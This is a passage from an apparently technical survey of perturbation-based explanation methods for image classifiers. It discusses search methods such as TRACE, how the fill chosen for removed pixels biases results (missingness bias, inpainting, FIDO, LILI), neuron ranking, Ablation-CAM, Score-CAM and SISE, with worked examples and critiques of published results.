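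Gu and colleagues also prove that the number of passes can grow linearly with the number of regions instead of quadratically. The proof assumes that the regions form a limited number of groups and the first region selected from each group contributes a lot while the others contribute little. This describes redundant evidence well, but it is hard to reconcile with F because, by the symmetry above, the last region in a group contributes exactly as much as it would have if selected first, so it can't contribute little. The assumption fits better when the search uses only f(S), which they mention as an option but don't use in their main experiments.

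The measured savings don't depend on the proof. With 64 regions, the later study reports 1,750 passes for PhaseWin, 1.9 times as many as in the first experiment, while greedy search needed 2.3 times as many. If the number of passes for greedy search is quadratic in the number of regions, the number for PhaseWin grew somewhat faster than linearly. This is only a rough check because the two experiments used different superpixel algorithms.

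### TRACE

Both methods build a ranking one region at a time, so an early choice can block a better combination. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when regions A and B are both visible, 0.3 when C is visible but A and B are not both visible, and 0 otherwise. A greedy search on f(S) starts with C and reaches only 0.3 with two regions, although A and B together would give 1.

TRACE, which *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* introduced in July 2026, searches for the whole set at once. The analyst chooses its size k in advance. With 64 regions and k = 8, there are about 4.4 billion possible sets, so TRACE samples them:

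1. Give every region the same weight θ.
2. Draw M masks with exactly k regions each. To draw one, add random noise to every region's weight and keep the k highest.
3. Run the network on each masked image and record the class score.
4. Take the best-scoring masks and compute p, the share of them that contain each region.
5. Pull p slightly towards k/n, the share expected by chance, so that no region loses all chance of selection.
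6. Move each region's weight part of the way towards log(p / (1 − p)).
7. Repeat from step 2 for R rounds, then return the best mask seen in any round.

The search takes at most R × M forward passes, however many regions there are. It may not find the best possible mask, and results vary slightly between runs.

TRACE can also provide the start of a full ranking. It orders the regions within its mask greedily, keeps just enough of them to reach 80% of the mask's score, and passes the rest to greedy search or PhaseWin. The same paper offers a simpler starting method, CoPAIR, which merges neighbouring regions into larger groups and tests the groups singly and in pairs. The average costs for correctly classified images with ResNet-101 and 64 regions, including the starting method, are:

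| Search | Forward passes per image |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 4,080 |
| CoPAIR, then greedy | 3,650 |
| TRACE, then greedy | 3,730 |
| PhaseWin | 1,750 |
| CoPAIR, then PhaseWin | 1,490 |
| TRACE, then PhaseWin | 1,520 |

A better start saves few passes compared with switching from greedy search to PhaseWin. All six need fewer passes than the 8,000 that RISE uses for ResNet50, but they work with coarser evidence because they cannot divide a region.

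### Searching for the class the network missed

A search can target any class, including the correct class of an image that the network misclassified. For 400 misclassified photographs of birds, Chen and colleagues searched for regions that raised the score of the correct species, and interpreted the parts left out as the cause of the error. With a plain 10 by 10 grid, the highest score they found for the correct species averaged 0.52, compared with 0.25 when they added regions in the order given by HSIC.

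The TRACE paper extends the idea to models that answer questions about images. Applying a single mask per image corrected 255 of 270 wrong answers by one model and 288 of 300 by another.

These results show that the model gives the right answer on some masked version of the image, but they are weaker evidence about what caused the original error. The search tries hundreds or thousands of patchwork images and keeps the one with the highest score for the target class, so some of that score may come from the model's odd responses to unusual images, much as with the adversarial masks of 2017. Regions of this size rule out fine patterns but still allow an enormous number of combinations. Running the same search for a species that isn't in the photograph would show how high a score it can produce without real evidence.

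## What replaces the removed pixels

A convolutional network can't skip a region, because its filters pass over every position in the image. An analyst who removes a dog's head from a photograph therefore has to replace it with something, such as a black shape, a grey shape or new scenery. If the network's score for "dog" then falls, the cause may be the loss of the head or the presence of whatever replaced it.

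No replacement pixel value is neutral. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) trace the popularity of black to the idea that inputs near zero have little effect on a simple model. They call the choice arbitrary once the mask covers only part of the image or the network adds constants of its own. Zero is also ambiguous, because many programs subtract the average colour of the training images before the pixels reach the network. A zero is therefore black if inserted before that step and grey if inserted after it.

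The border of the filled area can also affect the network. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, set a square in the middle of a dog photograph to zero and found that the square's top edge showed up as a bright line in the activity after the first block of ResNet-50. They suspect the abrupt jump to zero triggered filters that respond to edges.

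### Five kinds of fill

Each common fill has its own weakness:

| Fill | One way it can fail |
|---|---|
| Black | Changes nothing where the image is already black, as in parts of a brain scan |
| Mean colour | Leaves an outline that may give the object away |
| Blur | Leaves large shapes and colours recognisable |
| Random noise | May lower the score by disrupting the network, whatever it covers |
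| Generated content | May put the removed object back |

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) compared several fills on 1,000 bird photographs. They outlined each bird with a segmentation network, replaced the pixels inside the outline, and recorded how often Inception-v3 still classified the species correctly. One of the fills came from an inpainter, a neural network that fills gaps in images with plausible content.

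| What fills the bird's outline | Correct species |
|---|---|
| The original bird | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blurring removes less evidence than the other replacement methods. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred entire photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, the probability of the original class still averaged 0.32. A blurred region can get a low importance value because much of its evidence is still visible.

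The paper concludes that the inpainter removes the bird more effectively than blurring or filling with grey. But noise gave an even lower accuracy, and its images look much less natural. A low accuracy could mean that the bird's features are gone or that the fill itself causes errors, and this test can't distinguish the two. Accuracy also shouldn't necessarily fall to chance when the bird is removed, since the lake behind a water bird is real evidence about its species.

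The grey images still contain a bird-shaped hole. Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that the shape of a mask can reveal the class, which distorts estimates of how much a network relies on the object. If a network recognises the silhouette, removing the bird lowers the score less than it should, so the bird looks less important than it is.

Lindl and colleagues tried eight simple fills in LIME on one photograph of a sticking plaster. The fills included black, the mean colour of the region, the mean colour of the whole image and several colours taken from neighbouring regions or the image border. None of them led LIME to rank the plaster as the most important region. The researchers say simple fills fail when the new colour is close to the old one or when the shape of the region reveals its content.

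Removed pixels are harder to replace in specialised images. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* warns that a solid patch on a microscope slide doesn't look like tissue, which distorts the heat map.

### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues measured how much a fill can distort a network's output, an effect they call missingness bias. They compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of them, either at random or by estimated importance, with the most or the least important first.

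For ResNet-50, Jain and colleagues painted the removed patches black. For ViT-S, they instead deleted the tokens for those patches. This works because ViT-S processes each patch as a token with a code for its position and accepts any number of tokens.

When half the patches were blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The black squares look a little like a crossword, so the network seemed to be classifying the mask. ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the least important patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was black, its new predictions were largely unrelated to the photograph. ViT-S's predictions changed much less often, and usually to a related class.

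Jain and colleagues found similar results when they replaced black with the average colour, a random colour or random pixels, and when they replaced ResNet-50 with VGG-16 or Inception-v3. Blur reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Very large patches also reduced it, which should favour methods that remove large regions. Part of the transformer's advantage comes from its architecture, because ViT-S did much better than ResNet-50 even when its patches were painted black. Deleting the tokens instead improved its results further.

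Balasubramanian and Feizi later found more evidence that networks respond to the pattern of the mask. Blacking out random patches lowered ResNet-50's accuracy faster than blacking out the most important patches first, although we would expect the opposite if accuracy depended only on what is missing. The important patches tend to lie together and form one dark area, while random patches form a maze-like pattern.

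### What the fill does to LIME

LIME switches off about half the regions in each copy, so missingness bias affects nearly all of its data. Jain and colleagues ran it on the same small patches with eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. For every pair of colours, they compared the patches that LIME ranked highest. On ResNet-50, the explanations agreed hardly more than random ones. The regression had only 1,000 masks for 196 patches, and the resulting noise probably made the ranking more sensitive to colour. On ViT-S, the explanations agreed perfectly, but only because the removed patches' tokens were deleted, which left no fill colour to change.

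They then removed the highest-ranked patches and counted how often the network changed its answer. ResNet-50 changed its answer about equally often whether the ranking came from its own LIME explanation, another network's explanation or chance. A mask found with a version of Fong and Vedaldi's search did no better. The test therefore couldn't separate good explanations from random ones on ResNet-50. This doesn't prove that the explanations were worthless, because the test itself painted patches black and so had the same bias. On ViT-S, the network's own explanation clearly did best.

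Agarwal and Nguyen examined the ResNet-50 predictions to which LIME fits its regression. Across 100,000 of LIME's grey-filled copies, made from 200 photographs, 20.5% of the predictions fell into three classes ("jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom). An even spread over ImageNet's 1,000 classes would put 0.3% in those three. With inpainted copies, the predictions were spread almost evenly across the classes.

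In one photograph, covering part of a freight car with a grey square lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out much of the background while leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003, but inpainting the background instead lowered it much less. The two grey results alone would suggest that the network relies on the background far more than on the car.

When most copies score near zero regardless of what they show, the regression has little variation to fit, and much of the ranking is due to chance. The fill affects occlusion less, because occlusion covers only one area at a time, but it still changes the scores. Across 1,000 photographs, a grey square 53 pixels wide changed the class probability by an average of 0.09 when it lay entirely outside the object's box. An inpainted square changed it by 0.04. Some of the change in both cases may reflect real use of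 the background, but the extra 0.05 probably comes from the grey.

### Removing pixels without a fill

Deleting tokens avoids the choice of a replacement colour. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of occlusion that deletes each of a transformer's 196 tokens in turn, records the drop in the class probability and checks whether the influential tokens lie outside the object. This takes 197 forward passes, including one for the untouched image. The method still misses redundant evidence because it removes one region at a time. The remaining tokens also keep their position codes, so a network could in principle detect the shape of the gap.

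A map made this way explains the transformer. Someone who needs to explain a ResNet can't use it, and for that case Balasubramanian and Feizi propose layer masking, which carries the mask through the network alongside the image. At each layer, the procedure is:

1. Extend the visible area slightly into the gap, giving each new cell the average of its neighbours. The extension is as wide as the layer's filter.
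2. Apply the layer as usual.
3. Make a new mask that keeps every output that depended on at least one visible input.
4. Pass the output and the new mask to the next layer.

Near the end of the network, where it would normally average over the whole image, layer masking averages only over the visible cells. The extension prevents the artificial edge described above. With half of the 16-pixel patches removed at random, ResNet-50's accuracy stayed above 70%. Transformers were still more robust. Layer masking needs full access to the network and a modified version of each type of layer, so using it with LIME or RISE would make them white-box methods.

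Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the network alone and correct its output. They measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on altered and on original images:

bias = Σ_c q_c · log(q_c / p_c)

where p_c is the share of original images assigned to class c and q_c the share of altered ones. If a network labels half of the original scans "healthy" and half "tumour", but labels 90% of the altered scans "healthy", the bias is 0.37. It is zero when the shares are equal.

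MCal replaces the raw class scores z with Wz + b. It chooses the matrix W and the constants b so that the corrected prediction for an altered image matches the network's prediction for the original. This is a convex problem, so the fitting can't get stuck in a poor local solution. The paper tests MCal on medical images, using a vision transformer with image patches painted black, and reports that LIME and KernelSHAP ranked regions better on brain scans after the correction.

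The measure counts some legitimate changes in prediction as bias. If black patches hide a tumour, the network should predict "healthy" more often, but MCal trains the correction to restore the "tumour" prediction even in those cases.

If the analyst explains raw scores, a single correction gives LIME no information beyond what its existing class maps contain. LIME's coefficients are linear in the scores, so b changes only the intercept and W only mixes the maps for the different classes. Correction can do more if the analyst explains probabilities or uses a separate correction for each share of removed patches. Sridhar and colleagues recommend separate corrections because the bias depends strongly on how much of the image is missing.

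### FIDO

Generated fills keep the network as it is and try to make the altered images more natural. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, start from the same idea as prediction difference analysis, which averages the prediction over likely contents of a patch. Their method, FIDO (fill-in the dropout region), applies it to masks of any shape and searches for the best one:

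1. Give every cell of a 56 by 56 grid a probability of being kept, starting at 0.5.
2. Draw a batch of on-off masks from these probabilities.
3. Fill the removed parts of each copy with an inpainter, which takes the kept parts as its input.
4. Compute the log-odds of the class, and subtract a penalty for the size of the kept area.
5. Use gradients to adjust the probabilities, and repeat 300 times.

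The final probabilities form the heat map, which takes about a minute per image. The masks have to be on or off because an inpainter requires each pixel to be marked as either missing or present. Chang and colleagues also tried applying a cut-off to Fong and Vedaldi's continuous masks so that they could use an inpainter, but the results varied greatly with the cut-off.

They compared six fills within FIDO on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. One of their measures is the saliency metric, introduced by Dabkowski and Gal:

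log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

Here a is the share of the image inside the smallest box around the highlighted pixels, and p is the class probability when that box is cut out and enlarged to full size. A low value means the network can recognise the class from a small box. The other measure, localisation error, is the share of images in which the box fails to match one drawn by a person.

| Fill used in FIDO | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
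|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random noise | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Weaker generative model | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Strong inpainter | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The strong inpainter gives FIDO its best saliency metric and its worst localisation error. Chang and colleagues explain that FIDO marks only the few pixels the network needs when it uses this inpainter, so its boxes are smaller than those people draw. The saliency metric supports this explanation, since it crops the image and uses no inpainter.

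But the kept region may also be small because the inpainter supplies the rest of the object. When Agarwal and Nguyen gave the same inpainter 50 photographs with only the bird visible, it filled in the background with feathers and beaks. It had learned to extend a background into the space left by a missing object, not to generate a background from the object alone. In such an image, some of the evidence for the class comes from the inpainter, but FIDO attributes it to the kept pixels.

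Agarwal and Nguyen prefer to search for the smallest region whose inpainting sharply lowers the class score. Chang and colleagues had rejected this goal because it produced more artefacts. A mask can lower one class's score by raising any of the 999 others, which is easier than raising one particular class. Agarwal and Nguyen's method had a lower localisation error than Chang and colleagues' method, FIDO (24.0% against 27.9%), and a better deletion score. However, the two methods also use different search procedures, so the comparison doesn't show which goal is better.

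*Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) argues that generative fills constrain the explanation too strongly. It keeps FIDO's search but replaces the inpainter with knockoffs, artificial values designed to imitate the statistical relations among the original values.

### LIME with an inpainter

Agarwal and Nguyen also put their inpainter into occlusion and LIME, changing nothing but the fill. They call the second version LIME-G. The ImageNet results for ResNet-50 were:

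| Method | Localisation error, usual fill | Localisation error, inpainted | Deletion score, usual fill | Deletion score, inpainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 41.9% | 39.0% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.1% | 26.6% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Mask search | 24.4% | 24.0% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

The gains are small but consistent. The deletion test replaced pixels with zeros, so it didn't favour the inpainted versions. But on the saliency metric, LIME-G scored about the same as LIME.

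Phang and colleagues found less benefit from inpainting when they trained networks to produce masks. With a fixed classifier, localisation error was 36.1% without any special fill, 36.2% with blur, and 39.4% and 39.6% with two inpainters. One inpainter improved the saliency metric from 0.04 to −0.03. How much an inpainter helps seems to depend on both the method and the measure.

LILI (leveraging inpainting for local interpretability) is a newer version of LIME-G. Lindl and colleagues replaced the 2018 inpainter with LaMa, a more recent and fairly small one, and tested the result with Inception-v3. To measure realism, they compared 10,000 photographs with five altered copies of each. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which summarises each set by the averages and covariances of 2,048 internal features of Inception-v3 and computes how far apart the summaries are:

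| Method | Realism distance | Best mean saliency metric | Agreement between runs | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (mean colour) | 30.5 | −1.625 | 0.889 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G (older inpainter) | 56.5 | −1.744 | 0.723 | 8.7 to 9.2 |
| LILI | 6.7 | −1.816 | 0.852 | 12.1 to 12.6 |

By this measure, images filled in by the older inpainter were less realistic than images filled with flat patches of mean colour, so the results for LIME-G and FIDO partly reflect the limits of an early generator.

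LILI's large gain in realism brought only a modest gain in the saliency metric. Its difference of 0.19 from LIME is equivalent to a box 17% smaller with the same class probability. The values came from 100 photographs and varied by much more than 0.19 between photographs. The table also shows the best of four settings for each inpainting method, whereas LIME had only one.

LILI's rankings were slightly less repeatable than LIME's. Lindl and colleagues suggest that this is because LIME always fills a given superpixel with the same colour, while an inpainter's fill depends on which other superpixels are missing. Agarwal and Nguyen, however, found that LIME-G's maps varied less between runs than LIME's. Their version of LIME filled superpixels with grey instead of their mean colour, and they used half as many masks as Lindl and colleagues and a different classifier. Grey may be an especially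 unstable choice, which may explain most of LIME-G's advantage.

### Why an inpainter redraws the object

In one of Lindl and colleagues' photographs, the mask covered three rose hips, but its superpixels didn't quite reach the edge of the fruit. LaMa extended the thin red slivers that remained and painted the rose hips back, and the class probability stayed high. A regression on such copies would make the rose hips appear not to matter.

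LILI addresses this by widening every mask by a few pixels. With 8 extra pixels, LaMa replaced the rose hips with background and the probability dropped sharply. But the wider mask also covers parts of the neighbouring superpixels. A 30-pixel square widened by 8 pixels on each side has 2.35 times its original area, so the coefficient for that superpixel partly reflects the effect of its neighbours. On average, the saliency metric was best with 3 extra pixels, and it was worse with 8 than with none.

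Widening can't help when the rest of the image implies the missing part. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's example, a dog's snout is removed but its body and ears are still visible, so the most likely fill is another snout. A better inpainter will restore the missing part more often, and the realism distance won't show this, because a fill that restored every photograph perfectly would have a distance of zero.

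### The generator's assumptions

The case for generated fills is that a network's output means little on images unlike its training data. Chang and colleagues consider any explanation based on such images unsatisfactory. They accept that their method can only be as good as its generative model, but they expect generative models to improve.

Better models wouldn't remove the main objection, which is that the map describes the generator as well as the classifier. The three-region classifier shows how. Suppose an inpainter that is given only the background, C, paints in the animal 90% of the time, because that background usually contains one. The average score for C alone rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.82. If the other seven scores stay the same, the equally weighted regression gives:

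| Region | Coefficient with clean removal | Coefficient with this inpainter |
|---|---|---|
| A (one eye) | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| B (other eye) | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.28 |

The background now ranks first, although the classifier hasn't changed and the background still adds only 0.1 to its output. The inpainter uses the background to predict the animal, and the regression attributes the effect of that prediction to the classifier.

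The figure of 0.82 is correct if an analyst wants the classifier's average prediction for photographs with this background, but it is badly misleading if the analyst wants to know whether the classifier itself uses the background. A plain colour doesn't add information about the scene, but it may change the classifier's output for reasons unrelated to the missing region.

An analyst can repeat the experiment with several fills, as Fong and Vedaldi did. If removing a region lowers the score with all of them, no single fill is likely to have caused the drop. Finding a region unimportant with every fill is weaker evidence, because the sticking plaster did not rank first with any of the eight simple fills.

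## Combining altered inputs with the network's internal features

An inpainter adds a second network to the explanation. Other methods instead record or change the internal activity of the network being explained. Lengerich and colleagues presented an early example at a 2017 workshop. They wanted to explain decisions in terms of the features a network computes rather than pixels, hoping that engineers could use the results to correct faulty networks, such as one a robot uses to recognise people.

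### Ranking neurons under noise

One method runs the network on 50 noisy copies of the image, then ranks the neurons in each layer by one of two measures. For each of the top five neurons in a layer, it sets all other activity in that layer to zero and traces what remains back to the pixels, using a network that runs the layers' operations in reverse. The area of the image that this trace reaches is the neuron's patch.

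Lengerich and colleagues multiply each pixel by a noise factor drawn from 1 + N(0, 0.1), but they don't state whether 0.1 is a standard deviation or a variance, so a typical pixel may change by 10% or by 32%. This noise changes bright areas most and leaves black ones unchanged.

The first measure is the strength of the correlation between a neuron's activity z_i on copy i and the network's output o_i:

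|n Σ z_i o_i − (Σ z_i)(Σ o_i)| / √( [n Σ z_i² − (Σ z_i)²] · [n Σ o_i² − (Σ o_i)²] )

It runs from 0 to 1. Correlation ignores scale, so a neuron can get the same value whether the output varied by 0.3 across the copies or by 0.0003.

The second measure, which the paper calls activation precision, rewards neurons that hold steady under the noise. A neuron in their notation produces a grid of R by C values, and the printed formula averages over the grid:

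(1/RC) · Σ_r Σ_c 1 / [ Σ_i z_i(r,c)² − (Σ_i z_i(r,c))² ]

The bracket should be a variance, which would make this an average inverse variance. But the variance of n values is (1/n) Σ z_i² − ((1/n) Σ z_i)², and the printed version lacks both factors of 1/n. For a grid cell with mean m and variance v, the printed bracket equals

n·v − n(n − 1)·m²

With 50 copies, the printed formula gives a negative value unless the standard deviation is more than seven times the mean. Two cells with a mean of 1 and standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 have true inverse variances of 100 and 4, but the formula gives −0.000408 and −0.000410. A cell with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets −0.000102 and would rank above both, so the formula mostly favors cells with strong activity. The same factors are missing from two older measures that the paper calls variances, which suggests an error in the notation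 rather than in the experiment.

Even a true inverse variance depends on scale. If one neuron's values are ten times another's, its inverse variance is a hundred times smaller, even though both vary equally relative to their size. The measure therefore favours neurons with low activity, which is presumably why Lengerich and colleagues first discard neurons whose activity falls below a threshold.

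They justify steadiness by arguing that all 50 copies show the same thing, so a perfect network would give the same output for all of them. They infer that steady neurons respond to features that generalise. However, the measure doesn't use the network's output, and a neuron that responds to a wall behind a person could be just as steady as one that responds to the person.

### The person-detection experiment

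Lengerich and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish photographs with people from photographs without. They used layers 3 to 9, because patches from earlier layers were very small and those from later layers covered most of the image. Five neurons in each of seven layers gave 35 patches per image. The researchers then judged by hand whether each patch contained any part of a person. They also trained a small second network on the selected patches and measured its accuracy. The table compares their two measures with four older ones, which use a neuron's activity on a single image or its weights to the next layer:

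| Ranking | On the person, top 5 | On the person, top 20 | Second network's accuracy, top 5 | Second network's accuracy, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of weights | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.607 | 0.703 |
| Variance of weights | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.787 | 0.948 |
| Sum of activity | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.734 | 0.862 |
| Variance of activity | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.711 | 0.857 |
| Correlation with output | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.705 | 0.931 |
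| Steadiness | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.940 | 0.901 |

These are averages over five test images with 35 patches each, or 175 patches in total, so the difference between 0.96 and 0.94 is three or four patches. The lead is clearer for the top 20 neurons, but it is still based on five images. Steadiness also has a large lead in the second network's accuracy with five neurons per layer, but that lead disappears with 20.

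The test is easy to pass because a patch counts as correct if it touches the person at all, which favours large patches. Ranking neurons by the sum of weights, as the paper defines it, ignores the image and picks the same neurons every time, yet 94% of those neurons' patches touched the person.

The table has no figure for neurons picked at random. *Understanding Convolutional Networks with APPLE* (Konam, Quah and colleagues, 2018) reports one from a similar experiment by an overlapping group of researchers, with 360 images of polar bears, dogs and people. Patches from random neurons touched the object in 54% of cases, compared with 91% to 93% for the four older rankings. All six rankings therefore probably find the object more often than random selection would. The 2017 experiment can't establish that the two new rankings are better at finding it than the older four, or that the network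 relied on the neurons they selected.

### Correlation and cause

A neuron's activity can correlate strongly with the output without affecting it, because the same noise changes both. Suppose the output is the activity of neuron U, which detects an edge. Neuron V detects the same edge and is always twice as active, but nothing connects it to the output. V's correlation with the output is 1, yet switching V off would change nothing. Correlation can also miss a neuron that does affect the output. If a neuron adds 0.7 to the output on every copy, its correlation with the output is undefined because its activity never varies, but switching it off would lower the output by 0.7.

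With only 50 copies, neurons can also correlate with the output by chance. In a layer of 512 neurons whose activity was unrelated to the output, about five would still show a correlation above 0.36, enough to fill the top five.

Lengerich and colleagues found that their two measures selected more and more of the same neurons as the network's accuracy rose during training. They take this to suggest that the neurons that most influence the output come to detect general features. The overlap is possible because a neuron can vary very little and still correlate with the output. But correlation is their only evidence of influence, so the finding needs to be tested by changing the neurons.

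### Removing feature maps: Ablation-CAM

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, run such a test on feature maps. A feature map is the grid of responses from one filter, and it shows where in the image the network found a certain feature. Ablation-CAM leaves the image alone, sets one feature map in the last convolutional layer to zero, and records the new class score. *FD-CAM* (2022), a later method that combines score-based and gradient-based weights, treats this as another kind of perturbation, in which the analyst varies the model instead of the input. The weight of map k, in the form that *Cluster-CAM* (2023) gives, is

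α_k = (S − S_k) / S

where S is the normal class score and S_k is the score without map k. The heat map is the weighted sum of all the feature maps, with negative values set to zero, enlarged to the size of the image. (If S is a negative raw score, the division reverses every sign, so the formula needs care for classes the network considers unlikely.)

Zero is a more natural replacement value for feature maps than black is for pixels. Once negative responses are set to zero, a zero in a feature map means that the network didn't detect the feature at that location. However, removing one map while related maps stay active may still produce a combination that never occurs with real photographs.

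Ablation-CAM can show that a feature map affects the score, which correlation can't. But it removes one map at a time, so it has the same weakness as occlusion. If the three-region classifier had one feature map per region, the map for each eye would get a weight of 0 and the background map would get 0.11.

Ablation-CAM's advantage over Grad-CAM, which weights the same feature maps by gradients, depends on the network. Desai and Ramaswamy kept only the most highlighted pixels of ImageNet photographs and measured the average fall in the network's confidence. With 30% of the pixels visible, confidence fell by 38.9% for Ablation-CAM and 43.4% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, and by 77.2% and 81.3% on AlexNet. On ResNet-50, with 20% visible, the falls were nearly equal, at 31.0% and 31.7%.

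They attribute this to ResNet-50's design. The network averages each final feature map, multiplies the average by a fixed weight w_k and adds up the results. Removing map k therefore lowers the raw score by w_k times the map's average, and the gradient already gives w_k. For such a network, Ablation-CAM runs a partial forward pass for each of 2,048 feature maps but reveals little that a single gradient calculation wouldn't.

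### Feature maps as masks: Score-CAM

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, return to altering the image, but take their masks from the network instead of drawing them at random:

1. Run the network on the image and save the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and rescale its values to run from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply the image by each of these masks, run the network on the result and record the class score S_k.
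4. Convert the scores into weights, add up the weighted feature maps and set negative values to zero.

RISE generates its masks without using the image, so most of them cut across objects. Score-CAM uses feature maps as masks, and these tend to follow something the network has detected, such as a head or a wheel, so fewer may be enough. VGG16 has 512 feature maps in its last convolutional layer, while RISE used 4,000 masks for the same network. Score-CAM also produces the same saliency map every time because it involves no random sampling. It needs no gradients, but it requires access to the feature maps, so it is not a black-box method.

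Score-CAM handles substitutes well because it shows the network one feature map's region at a time. In the three-region classifier, the masks for the two eyes score 0.8 each and the mask for the background scores 0.1. Like Gu and Tresp's single patches, Score-CAM has more trouble with regions that count as evidence only in combination, unless one feature map happens to cover them all.

The printed algorithm converts raw scores into weights with a softmax over the feature maps:

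α_k = exp(S_k) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

All the weights are positive, so no feature map can serve as evidence against the class. The formula also exaggerates differences between large scores and shrinks differences between small ones. Raw scores of 12, 10 and 8 become weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, while the toy scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 become 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. Wang and colleagues first subtract the score of a baseline image from every S_k, but this doesn't change the weights because softmax cancels any constant. In their photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "tiger cat" marked both animals without softmax and only the cat with it.

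The Score-CAM paper tested its method on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG16, hiding half the pixels according to each method's map. The class probability fell by an average of 31.5% for Score-CAM, 47.0% for RISE and 47.8% for Grad-CAM.

### Masks from several layers: SISE

Score-CAM's heat maps are blurry because it uses feature maps from the last convolutional layer, which are the coarsest. In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation*, Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2020) introduced SISE (semantic input sampling for explanation), which adds finer maps from earlier layers. SISE takes feature maps from the end of each convolutional block, where the grid becomes coarser. ResNet-50 has five such points, with 3,904 maps in all.

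The network computes these maps before its classifier stage, so many of them have nothing to do with the class in question. SISE computes the average gradient of the class score with respect to each map and discards those for which it is zero or negative. About 1,900 remain. They serve as masks, and each layer gets its own heat map, in which a pixel's value is

V(λ) = average over masks m of f(x ⊙ m) · m(λ) / Σ m

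This is RISE's weighted average, except that each score is divided by the mask's total size. A visible pixel therefore gets four times as much credit from a mask that keeps 10% of the image and scores 0.6 as from one that keeps 60% and scores 0.9. Without the division, it would get more credit from the larger mask.

SISE then merges the layers' heat maps from the earliest layer to the last. At each step it adds the next layer's map and erases everything outside that map's bright area. The earlier layers sharpen outlines, but they can't restore a region that a later layer's map leaves out.

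The gradient filter can also discard evidence before SISE tests it. In the three-region classifier, both eyes have a gradient of zero at the full image, so SISE would drop their maps. Masks made from the network's own feature maps can also fail to separate two regions. If every map that covers a dog's legs also covers the grass around them, the grass gets the same credit as the legs. RISE's random masks would eventually separate the two.

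For ResNet50, the methods compare as follows in the number of altered runs and the access they need:

| Method | Altered runs | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 8,000 | Inputs and outputs |
| Score-CAM | 2,048 | Feature maps of one layer |
| Ablation-CAM | 2,048, through the final layers only | Feature maps of one layer, and a way to overwrite them |
| SISE | About 1,900 | Feature maps of five layers, and gradients |

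Sattarzadeh and colleagues timed SISE at 9.21 seconds per image and RISE at 26.08. When they kept only the feature maps with a gradient above 30% of the layer's highest, SISE's time fell to 2.18 seconds and the result barely changed.

They also compared the methods by keeping the 15% of pixels that each map ranked highest and measuring the average fall in confidence, where lower is better:

| Network and images | RISE | Score-CAM | SISE |
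|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, everyday photographs | 39.6% | 39.8% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-50, everyday photographs | 39.8% | 35.4% | 30.9% |
| ResNet-101, steel defects | 63.3% | 64.3% | 61.1% |

Score-CAM's large lead over RISE on VGG16 disappears here, perhaps because the photographs differ or because the test shows 15% of the pixels instead of half. The network's feature maps clearly outperform random masks only on ResNet-50.

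Both papers report a much bigger advantage over RISE on another measure, the share of a heat map's total brightness that falls on the object. On ResNet-50, that share is 66.1% for SISE and 32.9% for RISE. But irrelevant pixels in a RISE map don't have a value of zero, so the background adds a lot to the total even when the map ranks the pixels well. When Sattarzadeh and colleagues took as many top-ranked pixels as the object contains and measured what share of them fell on it, the result was 61.6% for SISE and 55.6% for RISE.

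## How perturbation maps relate to gradient maps

SISE uses gradients only to choose which masks to test, while gradient maps take the importance values themselves from gradients. The plain gradient map, which Simonyan and colleagues introduced, gives pixel i the value

M_i = |∂S_c / ∂x_i|

where S_c is the score for class c and x_i is the pixel's value. The derivative is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel gets brighter. After one forward pass, a backward pass applies the chain rule layer by layer from the score down to the image and produces the derivatives for all 150,528 inputs at once.

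Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that a map of absolute gradients marks the pixels where a small change would alter the output most. They left this map out of their comparison because the absolute value hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

### Tiny changes and complete removal

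A derivative is the limit of ever smaller perturbations:

∂S/∂x_i = lim (h → 0) of [S(x with h added to pixel i) − S(x)] / h

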